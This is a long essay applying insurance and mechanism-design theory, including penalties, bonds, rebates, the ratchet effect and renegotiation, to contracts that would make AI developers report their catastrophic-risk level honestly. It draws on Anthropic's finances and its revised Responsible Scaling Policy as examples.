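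Weaker companies pay more to borrow. NDTV Profit's *CoreWeave Kicks Off Sale Of $4.3 Billion Loan Tied To Meta* reports a yield of about 16.7% on bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity and doesn't develop frontier models. At that rate, the discount factor is about 0.86 and the penalty is $619m. Morgan Stanley analysts cited in The Daily Upside's *Meta, SpaceX Detail New Financing Plans as Capital Squeeze Hits AI Industry* expect the gap between strong and weak borrowers to matter more as rates rise. A penalty that deters Alphabet might therefore not deter a small developer.

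The chance of failure also lowers the discount factor, because the owners of a company that has collapsed by year ten don't pay the penalty. If a company has a 5% chance of failing each year, its annual discount factor falls by 5%. But lenders know about this risk and charge for it. The 10% coupon already includes some compensation for possible default, so a separate allowance for failure would count part of the risk twice. Anthropic's finances give lenders some reason to worry. More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports $895.4bn of committed spending, mostly on computing, against revenue of $16.96bn in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's share prospectus warns that slower growth could strain its liquidity and raise the risk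 of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

A takeover has a similar effect if the owners can sell before the test at a price that ignores the penalty. A careful buyer would deduct the expected penalty, but a buyer that knows no more than the insurer can't tell how much to deduct. A hostile takeover of Anthropic looks unlikely for now. Its founders will control 50.1% of the vote on most matters through a single share, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The arrangement starts to wind down only after the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

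Managers make the announcement, and voting control does not keep any particular manager at the company for ten years. Suppose a manager has a personal discount factor of 0.95, a 16% chance of leaving each year, and no stake in the company after leaving. The manager will act as if the factor were 0.80, so a penalty of $322m is less than a third of the amount required. Anthropic's borrowing costs are not evidence of a factor as low as 0.80 for the company itself. Values that low, if realistic, probably apply to individual managers or companies close to failure.

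Some people in AI also doubt that the world in year ten will resemble today's. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* mentions an Anthropic employee who put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. That belief alone has little effect, because a 10% chance spread evenly over ten years raises the penalty at 0.95 from $322m to about $343m. But someone who sees even odds that AI will make today's contracts irrelevant within the decade would need a penalty of about $495m. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's core business plan is AI that improves itself. Executives who expect that plan to succeed soon may give little weight to a penalty due in 2036.

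### Penalties that a developer cannot pay

The condition also assumes that the developer can pay K. If the penalty has to be $1.0bn and the developer will have only $400m in year ten, limited liability removes the incentive to be honest, as it did with the one-year charge. Raising the penalty to $10bn makes no difference, because the developer can still lose only $400m. In Shavell's model (*The Judgment Proof Problem*, 1986), limited assets also weaken the incentive to be careful, and a party with few enough assets takes no care at all.

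All the sums in the example are proportional to the cost of an incident. The penalty is 3.2 times that cost at a discount factor of 0.95, 10 times at 0.80 and 99 times at 0.60. According to thezvi, Anthropic held $112.4bn in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3bn in short-term investments on 30 June 2026, so it could afford any of the penalties in the table. If each incident cost $50bn, however, the penalty at 0.95 would be $161bn, more than these holdings, which Anthropic also needs for its computing contracts. It could raise more by selling shares, but probably at a poor price after the incidents that caused it to fail the test.

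Limited liability also makes developers less willing to buy insurance. In one of Shavell's examples, a party with $30,000 that buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of its premium on losses it would never have paid itself. A risk-neutral party in that position buys no cover. A developer that could cause more damage than it can pay for would therefore have little reason to sign an announcement contract unless the law required it.

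A different problem arises when nobody brings the developer to court. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call this the "disappearing defendant" and distinguish it from the judgment-proof defendant, who is in court but can't pay. If the principal collects only half the time, doubling the penalty K restores the incentive, provided the developer can afford the larger sum. Raising K beyond what the developer can pay doesn't help.

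If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to collect a penalty. Anthropic's draft prospectus acknowledged that its technology poses "existential risks to humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls the inability to collect for such harms an "extreme judgment-proof problem". Insurers can't solve it because they couldn't pay either, and Trout adds that governments couldn't. The right side of the condition for honesty becomes zero, so no penalty is large enough. The test also fails, because as long as anyone is alive to read developers' records, those records contain no extinctions. A contract could at most test announcements about lesser incidents, which may not indicate the larger risk.

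### Testing sooner

Shortening the wait before a test reduces the effect of discounting. The table compares the single ten-year test with tests that repeat every year or every five years, starting each time with a clean record. The last column shows the expected cost of false alarms spread over the premium payments.

| Test | Penalty at 0.95 | Penalty at 0.80 | Penalty at 0.60 | Yearly cost of false alarms to an honest safe developer |
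|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year, no incident allowed | $79m | $94m | $125m | $3.75m |
| Every five years, none allowed | $130m | $229m | $662m | $5.0m |
| Every five years, one allowed | $334m | $586m | $1.7bn | $1.3m |
| After ten years, one allowed | $322m | $1.0bn | $9.9bn | $2.1m |

Testing every year nearly eliminates the effect of discounting, but also nearly eliminates the insurance. At 0.80, a developer that loses $100m receives full compensation and then pays a $94m penalty. This is essentially the one-year contract, in which honesty required the developer to bear the cost of its own incidents.

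The five-year test that allows one incident has both a smaller penalty and fewer false alarms than the ten-year test at 0.80 and 0.60, even though it catches only 26% of liars. A safe developer fails it only 2.3% of the time, so failure is 11.6 times as likely for a liar, compared with 7.2 times in the ten-year test. A principal can deter lies without catching most liars, as long as the ones it catches can pay a large enough penalty. Limited liability therefore also affects the choice of test. A poorer developer needs a stricter test with a smaller penalty, and honest developers will fail that test more often.

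### Taking the money at the start

The principal could instead collect the penalty in advance. A developer that announces "safe" posts a bond at signing. It gets the bond back with interest if it passes the test and loses it otherwise.

Suppose the bond earns interest at the rate implied by the developer's discount factor. A dollar posted today is then worth a dollar to the developer however long it is held, and the bond only has to equal the value of the savings divided by 0.624. That gives $193m at a discount factor of 0.95, $107m at 0.80 and $60m at 0.60. The required bond now falls as the developer becomes more impatient, because only the savings lose value with time. An honest safe developer loses nothing by waiting to get the bond back, and still expects to lose 13.8% of the savings to false alarms.

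This works only if somebody pays that rate. Suppose the developer's capital costs 10% a year and the principal keeps the bond in safe assets earning 4%. Each dollar deposited, returned with interest after ten years, is then worth 57 cents at signing. The smallest sufficient bond falls to about $129m, because a lying developer now also bears the cost of forgone interest. But an honest developer bears it too, and its expected cost rises from $14m to about $62m. At a discount factor of 0.60, the bond is little more than an entry fee, costing safe developers almost as much as risky ones. The principal could pay the full 10%, but it would lose six percentage points a year on the deposit. It could also hold the bond in the developer's own shares, which might earn the right return but would probably lose value after a run of incidents.

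A bond also doesn't help when impatience comes from something other than the cost of capital. A manager who expects to leave won't care if the company later loses its deposit. Owners who expect bankruptcy may assume that creditors will take the money anyway, although the principal at least knows it can collect. Forfeiting a bond also can't punish a developer whose systems have killed everyone.

The more ordinary problem is that some developers can't raise the money. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, studied rules that admit only parties with enough assets. These rules keep out parties that would take too little care, but they also keep out some whose work is worth more than the harm it is likely to cause. In Shavell's model, the best asset requirement is always lower than the full harm. A new AI company could be excluded because its profits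 may come too late to pay a sum due at the start. Compulsory insurance requires less money in advance, and Shavell finds it better than an asset requirement when insurers can observe care. When they can't, it may be worse, because an insured party has less reason to be careful.

A richer company could guarantee the penalty. Broadcom, which works with Google on chips, is guaranteeing about $42bn of senior debt in the Anthropic chip deal that Mint describes, so guarantees on this scale exist, though for debt rather than incidents. Shavell's 1986 article discusses making other parties liable, which reduces risk to the extent that they have assets and can control the injurer. Google and Amazon have the assets, but their Anthropic shares normally carry no votes, so any control would have to come from being its suppliers.

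### Rebates and deferred inspection

A developer that can't post a bond could build one up through its premiums. Developers that announce "safe" must then pay more at first than those that announce "risky". If everyone paid $20m a year and those that announced "safe" and passed got a refund, a risky developer could announce "safe" at no extra charge and have a 38% chance of the refund. In the example, developers that announce "safe" pay about $30.5m a year, and those that pass get a rebate of $374m after ten years, at a discount factor of 0.95. On average, in present value, a safe developer then pays $5m a year, and a risky developer pays $20m a year whichever announcement it makes.

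The rebate avoids the judgment-proof problem because the developer never owes a large sum at the end. The principal owes it instead, so the developer has to trust the principal to pay. Discounting is still a problem if the developer is more impatient than the principal. If the developer's discount factor is 0.80, the rebate has to be $1.16bn, but a fund earning 4% on the premiums would have only about $381m when the rebate is due, before paying any claims.

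Auction theory includes a closely related arrangement. *Distributionally Robust Auction Design with Deferred Inspection* (Bayrak and Bichler, 2025) builds on a 2024 model by Alaei and colleagues in which a seller doesn't know how much an object is worth to a buyer. The buyer bids, and the seller keeps the bid as a deposit. Later the seller observes the true value and pays a reward if the bid was accurate. In one of the paper's examples, a franchising company connects a new franchisee's computer systems to its own and checks the promised results against actual sales.

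For a buyer with true value w who considers a lower bid b, the condition for honesty is

w·x(w) − w + r(w) ≥ w·x(b) − b

where x is the chance of getting the object and r is the reward. A false bid earns no reward. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best auction of this kind brings in about 0.38 on average, compared with 0.25 for the best fixed price.

The analogy with AI is limited in two ways. First, inspection in the model is free and exact, so every liar fails it and no honest buyer does. If AI developers could be inspected this way in year ten, there would be no false alarms, and the penalty in the example would fall from $322m to $201m at a discount factor of 0.95. At 0.60 the penalty would still be $6.2bn, so better measurement alone doesn't offset heavy discounting. Second, the model has no discount factor. If the reward came ten years later, r(w) would have to be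 multiplied by v¹⁰, and at 0.80 the seller would have to offer a reward 9.3 times as large for the same effect.

Bayrak and Bichler also drop the assumption that the seller knows how values are distributed. If the seller knows only their range and wants the best worst-case revenue, deferred inspection brings no gain. To benefit from it, the seller needs at least some idea of the average value, and an insurer of AI developers may not have a reliable estimate.

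### Executives' pay and fees paid before harm

If the problem is that managers leave, the principal could require the company to hold back part of their pay. Suppose an executive's bonus rises by 1% of the company's savings. At a discount factor of 0.95, a ten-year lie is worth about $1.2m to that executive at signing, and $1.9m of withheld pay would deter it if the money earned the executive's own rate of return. This is small compared with a company bond, but the money has to remain at risk after the executive leaves, or executives with short tenures could again escape the penalty. Paying in company shares would be a weak substitute, because a $322m penalty would hardly affect the share price of a company worth more than $1 trillion. Executives may also gain from an understated risk in other ways, such as through lighter regulation, so $1.9m is a minimum. An honest executive at a safe developer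 would still lose the money 8.6% of the time and would probably want higher pay in return.

If a harm would leave nobody able to collect payment, the developer has to pay beforehand. Trout proposes a mandatory government programme in which developers pay a fee for each large training run, based on its estimated risk. Because the developer pays before any harm occurs, neither its discount factor nor its later solvency matters. Trout contrasts this with the fees that American nuclear plants paid for government indemnity, which depended only on a plant's maximum power output and so gave operators no reason to run it more carefully.

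Trout also considers Gabriel Weil's proposal that courts award punitive damages for smaller harms that are correlated with uninsurable ones. Developers would still pay after the event, but for events they survive. Trout objects that the proposal may be unconstitutional, that correlated harms may be hard to find, and that courts' estimates of the correlation would be so erratic that developers might prefer to spend their money on lawyers.

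But charging a fee in advance requires an estimate of the risk, which the principal lacks. Trout would get it by regularly surveying experts, including the developers, with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. Answering honestly is the best strategy for a respondent who has no other interests and expects most of the others to be honest. A developer does have another interest, because a lower estimate reduces its fee. Trout suggests either making the reward for honesty much larger or ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. The second option removes the reason to understate the risk, but it discards the developer's private information about its own systems and gives each developer a reason to exaggerate the risk of its competitors.

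## Making both sides keep to the contract

The penalties and rebates depend on both sides keeping promises years later. The principal promises to use the announcement only as the contract allows, and the developer promises to stay and to pay if its record turns out badly. The principal is the first to be tempted, because it can gain by breaking its promise as soon as the developer has told the truth.

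### What an honest answer costs in year two

Suppose the insurer can write contracts for only one year at a time. In year one it offers the two developers Stiglitz's menu of full cover for $14.7m or $44m of cover for $2.8m. The risky developer takes full cover and so reveals that it is risky. In year two the insurer has no reason to leave that developer an information rent, so it charges $22.7m, the most the developer would pay.

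If the risky developer had taken the small policy instead, it would have been just as well off in year one. The insurer would have thought it safe and offered it full cover for $5.8m in year two. Honesty therefore costs the risky developer $16.9m in year two, and a developer that foresees this will hide its type from the start.

Economists call this the ratchet effect and first studied it in planned economies. A planner who sees a factory produce more than expected will set a harder target next year, so the managers hold output down. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) analyses a planner who cannot commit to future targets. The factory has high or low productivity, and the relationship lasts two periods. In the planner's best available scheme, the factory sometimes hides its productivity and sometimes reveals it. Even when the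 factory reveals its productivity, the planner may have to offer first-period terms that would be wasteful if there were no second period.

The factory hides good news and the risky developer hides bad news for the same reason. An AI developer could have reason to hide both. For example, if it shows it can block a class of attacks cheaply, next year's rules may require it to.

A contract with one principal also doesn't stop others from using the announcement. A developer that tells a government fund its risk is 0.20 may also be telling regulators, courts and customers. Suppose this leads to restrictions that cost the developer $10m a year, on top of the extra $15m in premiums. Lying then saves it $25m a year. At a discount factor of 0.95, the penalty needed to deter lying in the single ten-year test rises from $322m to about $537m.

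### Why the insurer can't just pay for the truth

The insurer could compensate the risky developer in year one for what honesty will cost it in year two. If the small policy stays as it is and the developer doesn't discount, the insurer would have to give it full cover for free in year one and pay it $2.6m as well. But the safe developer would also want to take that offer, then refuse the $22.7m policy in year two, because going without cover that year leaves it no worse off than buying full cover for $5.8m. Both developers therefore choose the same policy, and the insurer can't tell which one is risky.

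Without discounting, only one menu can separate the safe developer from the risky one. It gives the safe developer no cover in year one and the risky developer full cover for $5.8m, and each is indifferent between the two options. This menu is a bad deal for the insurer, as the following comparison shows for one risky developer and twenty safe ones.

| What the insurer does | Profit over two years |
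|---|---|
| Commits to the two-year menu with experience rating | $19.1m |
| Cannot commit, and sells everyone the same policy in year one | $13.7m |
| Cannot commit, but separates the developers in year one | $4.9m |

In the middle row, every developer buys $52m of cover for $3.2m in year one. In year two, the insurer offers new terms that depend on whether the developer has had an incident. An insurer that cannot commit does better by not asking about risk in year one.

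Hosios and Peters (1989), in *Repeated Insurance Contracts with Adverse Selection and Limited Commitment*, studied this problem for a monopoly insurer over two periods. They found that without discounting, no equilibrium fully separates the types. In some equilibria every buyer makes the same choice in the first period, and in others a buyer's choice reveals its type only with some probability. Dionne and colleagues point out that buyers may then stop reporting accidents, because the insurer is still uncertain about their types after the first period and a report can change its estimate of their risk. A principal that cannot commit may therefore lose reliable loss records as well as truthful announcements.

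Discounting helps here, although it weakened the distant penalties of the longer contract. At a discount factor of 0.5, the insurer can keep the small policy unchanged and get the risky developer to reveal its risk by selling it full cover for about $6.1m. This still earns the insurer less than selling everyone the same policy. In the example, separating the developers earns more only when the discount factor is below about 0.11.

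Laffont and Tirole obtained a stronger result for a regulated firm whose efficiency can take any value in a range. If the regulator cannot commit, no first-period scheme fully separates the types, even when the firm discounts the future. Their proof considers a firm that imitates a slightly less efficient one. The firm's own first-period choice is already the best for its type, so a small departure from it costs little. That cost shrinks with the square of the difference between the types, while the second-period gain shrinks only in proportion to the difference, so a small enough lie is always profitable.

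This case is in one way closer to AI than the example with two types, because a real developer's risk could also be any number. But Laffont and Tirole's theorem about regulated firms is only an analogy for AI developers, because incidents depend partly on luck and the costs in their model do not.

### When both sides want to change the terms

Now suppose a court will enforce a two-year contract unless both sides agree to change it. The insurer can no longer raise the price on its own, which removes the ratchet. But once the risky developer has reported honestly, some of the terms that led it to do so will look pointless to both sides.

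In an extreme example from the two-year menu, a safe developer pays $54m for no cover after an incident. By the end of year one, the insurer knows the developer is safe because the developer chose the policy designed for safe developers. The insurer could then offer to add full cover, which costs the insurer $5m on average, for up to another $6.3m. The developer would accept, and both could gain.

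A risky developer that had posed as safe would get the same offer, and cover is worth more to it than to a safe one. If it expects the insurer to replace the harsh terms in this way, and also the milder terms that follow a quiet year, it gains about $5m a year by lying. So it lies, and the insurer can no longer learn anything from which policy a developer chooses.

*Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* describes the same conflict for a firm that insures itself against bad conditions. The firm's choice of employment in the first period reveals the conditions it faces, and the insurer and the firm can then agree on a more efficient plan for the second period that makes both better off. But if the firm expects this new plan when it makes its first choice, the constraints that made that choice truthful no longer hold.

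Dewatripont (1989), Hart and Tirole (1988) and Laffont and Tirole (1990) developed the general theory of renegotiation. As Dionne and colleagues summarise it, an insurer that cannot rule out renegotiation has to design a contract that leaves it only partly informed after the first period, so it learns the private information more slowly. The prospect of renegotiation can never improve a long-term contract. In many cases the best renegotiation-proof contract does no better than a series of one-year contracts, but in others it does better, for instance when the insurer can use experience rating and move money between years and between types.

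Dionne and Lasserre's infinite contract largely avoids this problem. An honest developer already has full cover at its full-information premium, so no change would benefit both sides. The penalty premium is more vulnerable because, in a contract that ends, the insurer could profit by offering a lower premium to unlucky safe developers that have dropped their cover. If developers expect that offer, the penalty deters them less.

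A lump-sum penalty is more likely to be enforced. Forgiving a $322m debt only moves money from the principal to the developer, so a principal that cares about profit, such as an insurer, has no reason to agree. It would settle for less if demanding the full amount would bankrupt the developer and leave little to collect, which is one more reason to choose a penalty the developer can pay.

### Why a government might not collect

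A government fund has less reason than an insurer to insist on payment. Suppose that by year ten hospitals, public agencies and the armed forces depend on a developer's systems, and the penalty would force it to close. The government may then lose more by collecting the penalty than by forgiving it or lending the developer the money. Developers have little reason to believe an advance promise never to rescue them, because the government gives up nothing by making it and the ministers who make it will probably have left office by the time the penalty is due. Laffont and Tirole likewise assume that a regulator cannot commit, because the current administration cannot bind future ones.

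If the government collects a penalty only half the time, the penalty has to be twice as large to keep the developer's expected payment the same. But a larger penalty is more likely to threaten the developer's survival, which makes a rescue more likely. Beyond some point, raising the penalty may even reduce what the developer expects to pay.

Holding the money in advance makes rescue harder to justify on these grounds. A developer that posted a bond has already managed without the cash for ten years, so keeping the bond is less likely to put it out of business than billing it would be. A sympathetic government could still return the bond, and a developer in financial trouble for other reasons would ask for it. This is an inference from the incentives, since no government has yet had to decide whether to enforce such a contract.

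### When the developer can leave

The developer may be tempted to leave the contract, usually after an incident. Cooper and Hayes allow for this in a version of their model with several competing insurers. Each insurer is bound for two years, but a buyer can switch at no cost after the first year. Rival insurers offer ordinary one-year policies and know neither the buyer's accident record nor which policy the buyer held.

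The original insurer then faces a no-switching constraint: whatever happened in year one, its terms for year two must be at least as good as a rival's. In symbols,

V(C₂ₛ | p) ≥ V(C* | p)

where C₂ₛ is the second-year policy after outcome s (an incident or a quiet year), C* is the rival's policy for that type, and p is the buyer's true probability of a loss. This puts a limit on how harshly the insurer can treat a buyer after an accident.

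For the two developers, suppose competition drives expected profits to zero and there is one risky developer for every five safe ones. (Such a market has an equilibrium only if risky developers are fairly common.) A rival would sell the safe developer about $13m of cover for $0.7m and the risky one full cover for $20m. If nobody discounts the future, the best two-year policy for the safe developer is as follows.

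| Safe developer's policy | Payment | Cover |
|---|---|---|
| Year one | $2.9m | $9.3m |
| Year two, after a quiet year | receives $1.5m | $20.8m |
| Year two, after an incident | $0.7m | $13.2m |

The cover in year one costs the insurer only about $0.5m on average, so the developer overpays by $2.4m. If it has no incident, it gets the money back in year two through a refund and cheaper cover. After an incident, it gets the same terms a rival would offer. The insurer can't punish a developer that is free to leave, so it collects the extra money first and withholds the reward if there is an incident. Economists call this front-loading, or "highballing" when they describe the insurer's profits.

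The contract still sorts the two developers, but the safe developer gains only the equivalent of about $12,000 a year compared with buying a one-year policy from a rival each year. If it could bind itself to stay for both years, it would gain about $225,000. Cooper and Hayes proved the general result that free exit limits the use of experience rating but does not end it. In *Repeated Moral Hazard and One-Sided Commitment*, Phelan (1993) similarly found that when the insured can walk away at the start of any period, insurers still provide some insurance, under a contract that no one wants to leave.

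Front-loading is a smaller version of the ten-year contract's rebate arrangement, and the developer again has to trust the insurer to return its money. *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Prepayment* (Karaivanov, 2026) examines a version that avoids part of that problem by holding some of the insured party's income in escrow. Prepayment makes it easier to keep that party in the arrangement, and in some cases allows full insurance, but it is ineffective when the party can hide its income. Money in escrow can hold a developer to a contract, but to reveal anything, the contract still needs an outcome that the principal can observe and a rule for forfeiting the money.

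Insurers could also share their records. A rival that sees an incident will charge more, so a developer could no longer escape its record by switching insurers. With one risky developer for every five safe ones, an incident raises the chance that a developer is risky from 17% to 44%. A rival relying on that record would charge about $11.7m for full cover. That is well above the $5m fair premium for a safe developer but far below the $54m in the two-year menu, so the prospect of paying a rival's price is a much weaker threat than the menu's penalty.

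Sharing the announcement along with the losses would bring back the problem of renegotiation. A rival insurer that learned a developer had chosen the "safe" policy could offer it generous cover for year two, and a risky developer would again gain by posing as safe. A shared register should therefore probably list incidents but not the terms each developer chose.

Compulsory cover stops a developer from going without insurance, but not from switching insurers. To prevent both, a regulator could attach the penalty to the developer's licence, so that every insurer has to collect it, or require all developers to use a single fund. A developer could still move its operations abroad, which is easier for a small company than for one with data centres in the country. A single fund would also have no competitors, so developers would need more protection from the ratchet.

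### How people respond when promises are weak

The ratchet effect is familiar in ordinary workplaces. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* cites three studies, from 1931, 1952 and 1979, that document workers deliberately restricting their output. It also notes that sales staff often earn a bonus for exceeding a quota that management adjusts to past sales. Laffont and Tirole quote a 1978 book by Katz and Kahn, who wrote that workers believed, with some factual basis, that management would not keep paying high piece rates to those who earned much more than the standard.

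Laboratory experiments suggest that people need time to learn this behaviour, and that competition can remove the reason for it. Cooper, Kagel, Lo and Gu (1999) had Chinese students and managers play a game between firms and a planner, and productive firms learned to hide their productivity only with experience. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found strong ratchet effects when workers and firms faced no competition, and almost none when they did. A worker whose employer cuts the pay rate can go elsewhere, so the employer has less to gain from exploiting what it has learned. This is encouraging for contracts with competing insurers but not for contracts with a regulator, since a developer can't change regulators without leaving the country.

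Insurance markets give some evidence about contracts that customers are free to leave. Hendel and Lizzeri (2003) studied American life insurance, where the contract binds the insurer but the customer can stop paying. They found that policies that charged more at the start cost less in total, in present value. This fits the theory, because customers who have paid in advance are less likely to leave when they turn out to be healthy. Dionne and Doherty (1994), in *Adverse Selection, Commitment, and Renegotiation*, found a pattern among California car insurers consistent with some of them using long-term contracts to attract low-risk drivers.

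These studies support the mechanisms, though at a much smaller scale. Car and life insurers can estimate the losses in each group closely because they have millions of customers, whereas there are few frontier AI developers. In the laboratory, a subject who hides productivity risks only a few dollars.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The AI industry has its own example of a commitment that did not last. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version set out capability levels and the safeguards each would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the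 original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026, mainly because of competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The policy adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

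In the announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
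- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which describes its highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

The company also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the change as basically giving up on hard commitments and relying on arguments the company itself finds reasonable.

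The new policy keeps some conditional commitments. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have good safety measures, it will delay as needed to match them. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it also remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this does not oblige it to pause, so outsiders have nothing to enforce.

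The episode involved no breach of contract, because the policy was voluntary and nobody outside the company could claim payment when it changed. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company that bore the burden of the pledge could therefore withdraw it. The episode is weak evidence about how an enforceable contract would fare, but good evidence that a developer's circumstances can change enough within two and a half years for it to want different terms.

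Anthropic's reasons also show some of the clauses such a contract would need. If the burden depends on what competitors do, the contract should state how, and someone other than the developer should judge whether the condition holds. Under the current policy, Anthropic itself decides whether it has a lead. The test also has to give a clear answer. Counting incidents is probably less ambiguous than deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, although the two sides could still disagree about what counts as an incident.

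### Ways to bind each side

No single legal device deals with all of these problems. The table compares five that a contract with an AI developer could use. They are proposals drawn from the theory, and their details would depend on each country's law.

| Device | What it would prevent | What would remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| A multi-year contract that courts enforce | One side changing the terms alone | Changes that both sides want |
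| A law limiting how the state may use the announcement | Harsher treatment for honest developers | Repeal by a later government |
| Money held by an independent trustee | Leaving without paying, or refusing to pay a rebate | Lies by developers that expect to get the money back anyway |
| A third party's consent to any change | Private deals to soften the penalty | Blocking of sensible changes |
| Compulsory cover with a shared incident record | Escaping a bad record by switching insurers | Moving abroad or hiding incidents |

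A regulator acting as the third party might consent too easily, for the same reasons it might rescue the developer. Other developers would be stricter in that role if they all paid into one fund and had to cover any penalty the fund failed to collect. But they would also have an incentive to refuse a competitor's reasonable requests, so the contract would need a way to appeal.

A partial promise by the state could also help. Laffont and Tirole report a 1985 result by Baron and Besanko in which the regulator may change the terms in the second period but must treat the firm fairly, and the firm must stay. Full separation in the first period is then possible. A legal rule against unfair treatment is easier to imagine than a promise to ignore information for ten years. Both obligations are needed because the fairness rule protects an honest firm from the regulator, and the duty to stay stops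 a firm from taking a generous first-year payment and leaving.

A fairness rule might forbid the regulator from raising an AI developer's premiums or adding restrictions because of the developer's announcement alone, while allowing it to act on new evidence. Courts would often find it hard to tell whether the announcement or the evidence had prompted a decision, because a regulator that wanted to punish an honest admission could usually find some new evidence to cite.

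### The case for leaving room to change

A contract that nobody can change would also be a bad one. Anthropic's policy went through eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. The company notes that large language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote the first version, but by February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and take many steps on their own. A ten-year contract signed in 2023 would have defined incidents for products that developers have largely replaced.

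Public works contracts have the same difficulty, even though their technology changes much more slowly. *Dynamic Procurement Under Uncertainty* (Arve and Martimort, 2016) cites a finding by Britain's National Audit Office that most deals under the Private Finance Initiative, a scheme for privately financed public services, need to be changed over time. Most of the changes add work rather than alter the original service. Boston's "Big Dig" highway project led to changes in more than 150 contracts.

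Arve and Martimort model a firm that supplies an agency with a basic service in both periods and an extra project in the second, and has private information about the cost of each. The best long-term contract usually does not survive renegotiation. The agency commits to a smaller extra project than it would otherwise want, because this makes it cheaper to get the firm to reveal the true cost of the basic service, but once the firm has revealed that cost, the agency wants to enlarge the project.

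They find an exception when the firm's aversion to a given risk does not depend on how rich it is. The agency then loses nothing by contracting for the basic service now and the extra project later. In other cases, a long-term contract for both has some value, which the agency loses by separating them. The theorem is about procurement, but it suggests a way to divide an AI contract. The developer would announce the risk of its current systems, then make a new announcement under new terms for each major new model.

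This only works if a developer's earlier announcement stays binding after it makes a new one. Suppose a developer understates the risk of one model, replaces the model after eighteen months, and has the first penalty cancelled as part of the new agreement. It would keep the savings from understating the risk, and its announcement would never be tested. The contract could let the two sides change premiums and definitions for later periods but keep the bond for the earlier announcement with the trustee until that announcement has been tested.

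If the principal can reopen the terms whenever it learns something, the ratchet effect returns in full. Fixed revision dates are better, because neither an honest announcement nor a bad year can trigger a revision. But developers will still be reluctant to reveal much just before a date on which the principal can use it against them. More frequent dates keep the contract up to date with the technology but shorten the time an honest developer can rely on the promised terms.

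## When the developer's risk or its own estimate changes

Revision dates matter because a truthful announcement can later become false. Dionne and Lasserre's test relies on a fixed type, whose average loss settles at one figure that the insurer can compare with the announcement. Suppose a developer truthfully announces 0.05, and after five years its risk rises to 0.20. It then has a 36% chance of failing the ten-year test that allows one incident, compared with 8.6% if its risk had stayed the same. A fall in risk can also help a dishonest developer pass. If a risky developer announces 0.05 and becomes safe two years later, its chance of failing is only 18%, instead of 62%.

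### What an old record says about a new model

AI developers replace their products quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranks models on a capabilities index. The lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held first place for about seven weeks. These figures cover the whole industry, so they overstate how often any one company replaces its best model. But most of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so an insurer could expect to cover at least one new model every year.

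A principal can't learn much about a model's risk in six months. If it starts with even odds that the model is safe or risky, six months without an incident lowers the chance that the model is risky to about 48%. If each model's risk were unrelated to the last one's, the principal would go back to even odds with every release, and even after ten years it would know no more about the current model than it could learn from that model's own six months of records.

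A developer's safety practices may last longer than its models: how thoroughly it tests, how closely it monitors, and how readily it delays a release. Similarly, a car insurer keeps a driver's record when the driver buys a new car, because much of the risk comes from the driver.

Suppose each developer releases one model a year. A careful developer's model is safe nine times in ten, and a careless developer's model is safe half the time. Their average risks are 0.065 and 0.125 a year. Since these averages don't change, the developers could announce them, and the long-run test would apply as it did to a fixed type. But the averages are closer together than 0.05 and 0.20, so the test is weaker. The careful developer fails the ten-year test 13% of the time and the careless one 36%, a ratio of less than three to one, compared with about seven to one before.

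There is little evidence that a developer's safety practice is stable. Staff, procedures and monitoring tools presumably carry over from one model to the next, but Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause within two and a half years. To settle the question, an insurer would need incident records from several developers over several generations of models, to check whether the records differ more between developers than between one developer's models. No such records appear to be public.

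### Asking again when the developer knows more

A contract can also allow the developer's type to change and require the developer to report it more than once. *Sequential Screening* (Courty and Li, 1998) studies a seller whose customers, when they sign, know only roughly what they will want. Each customer chooses from a menu at the start, then chooses again after learning more.

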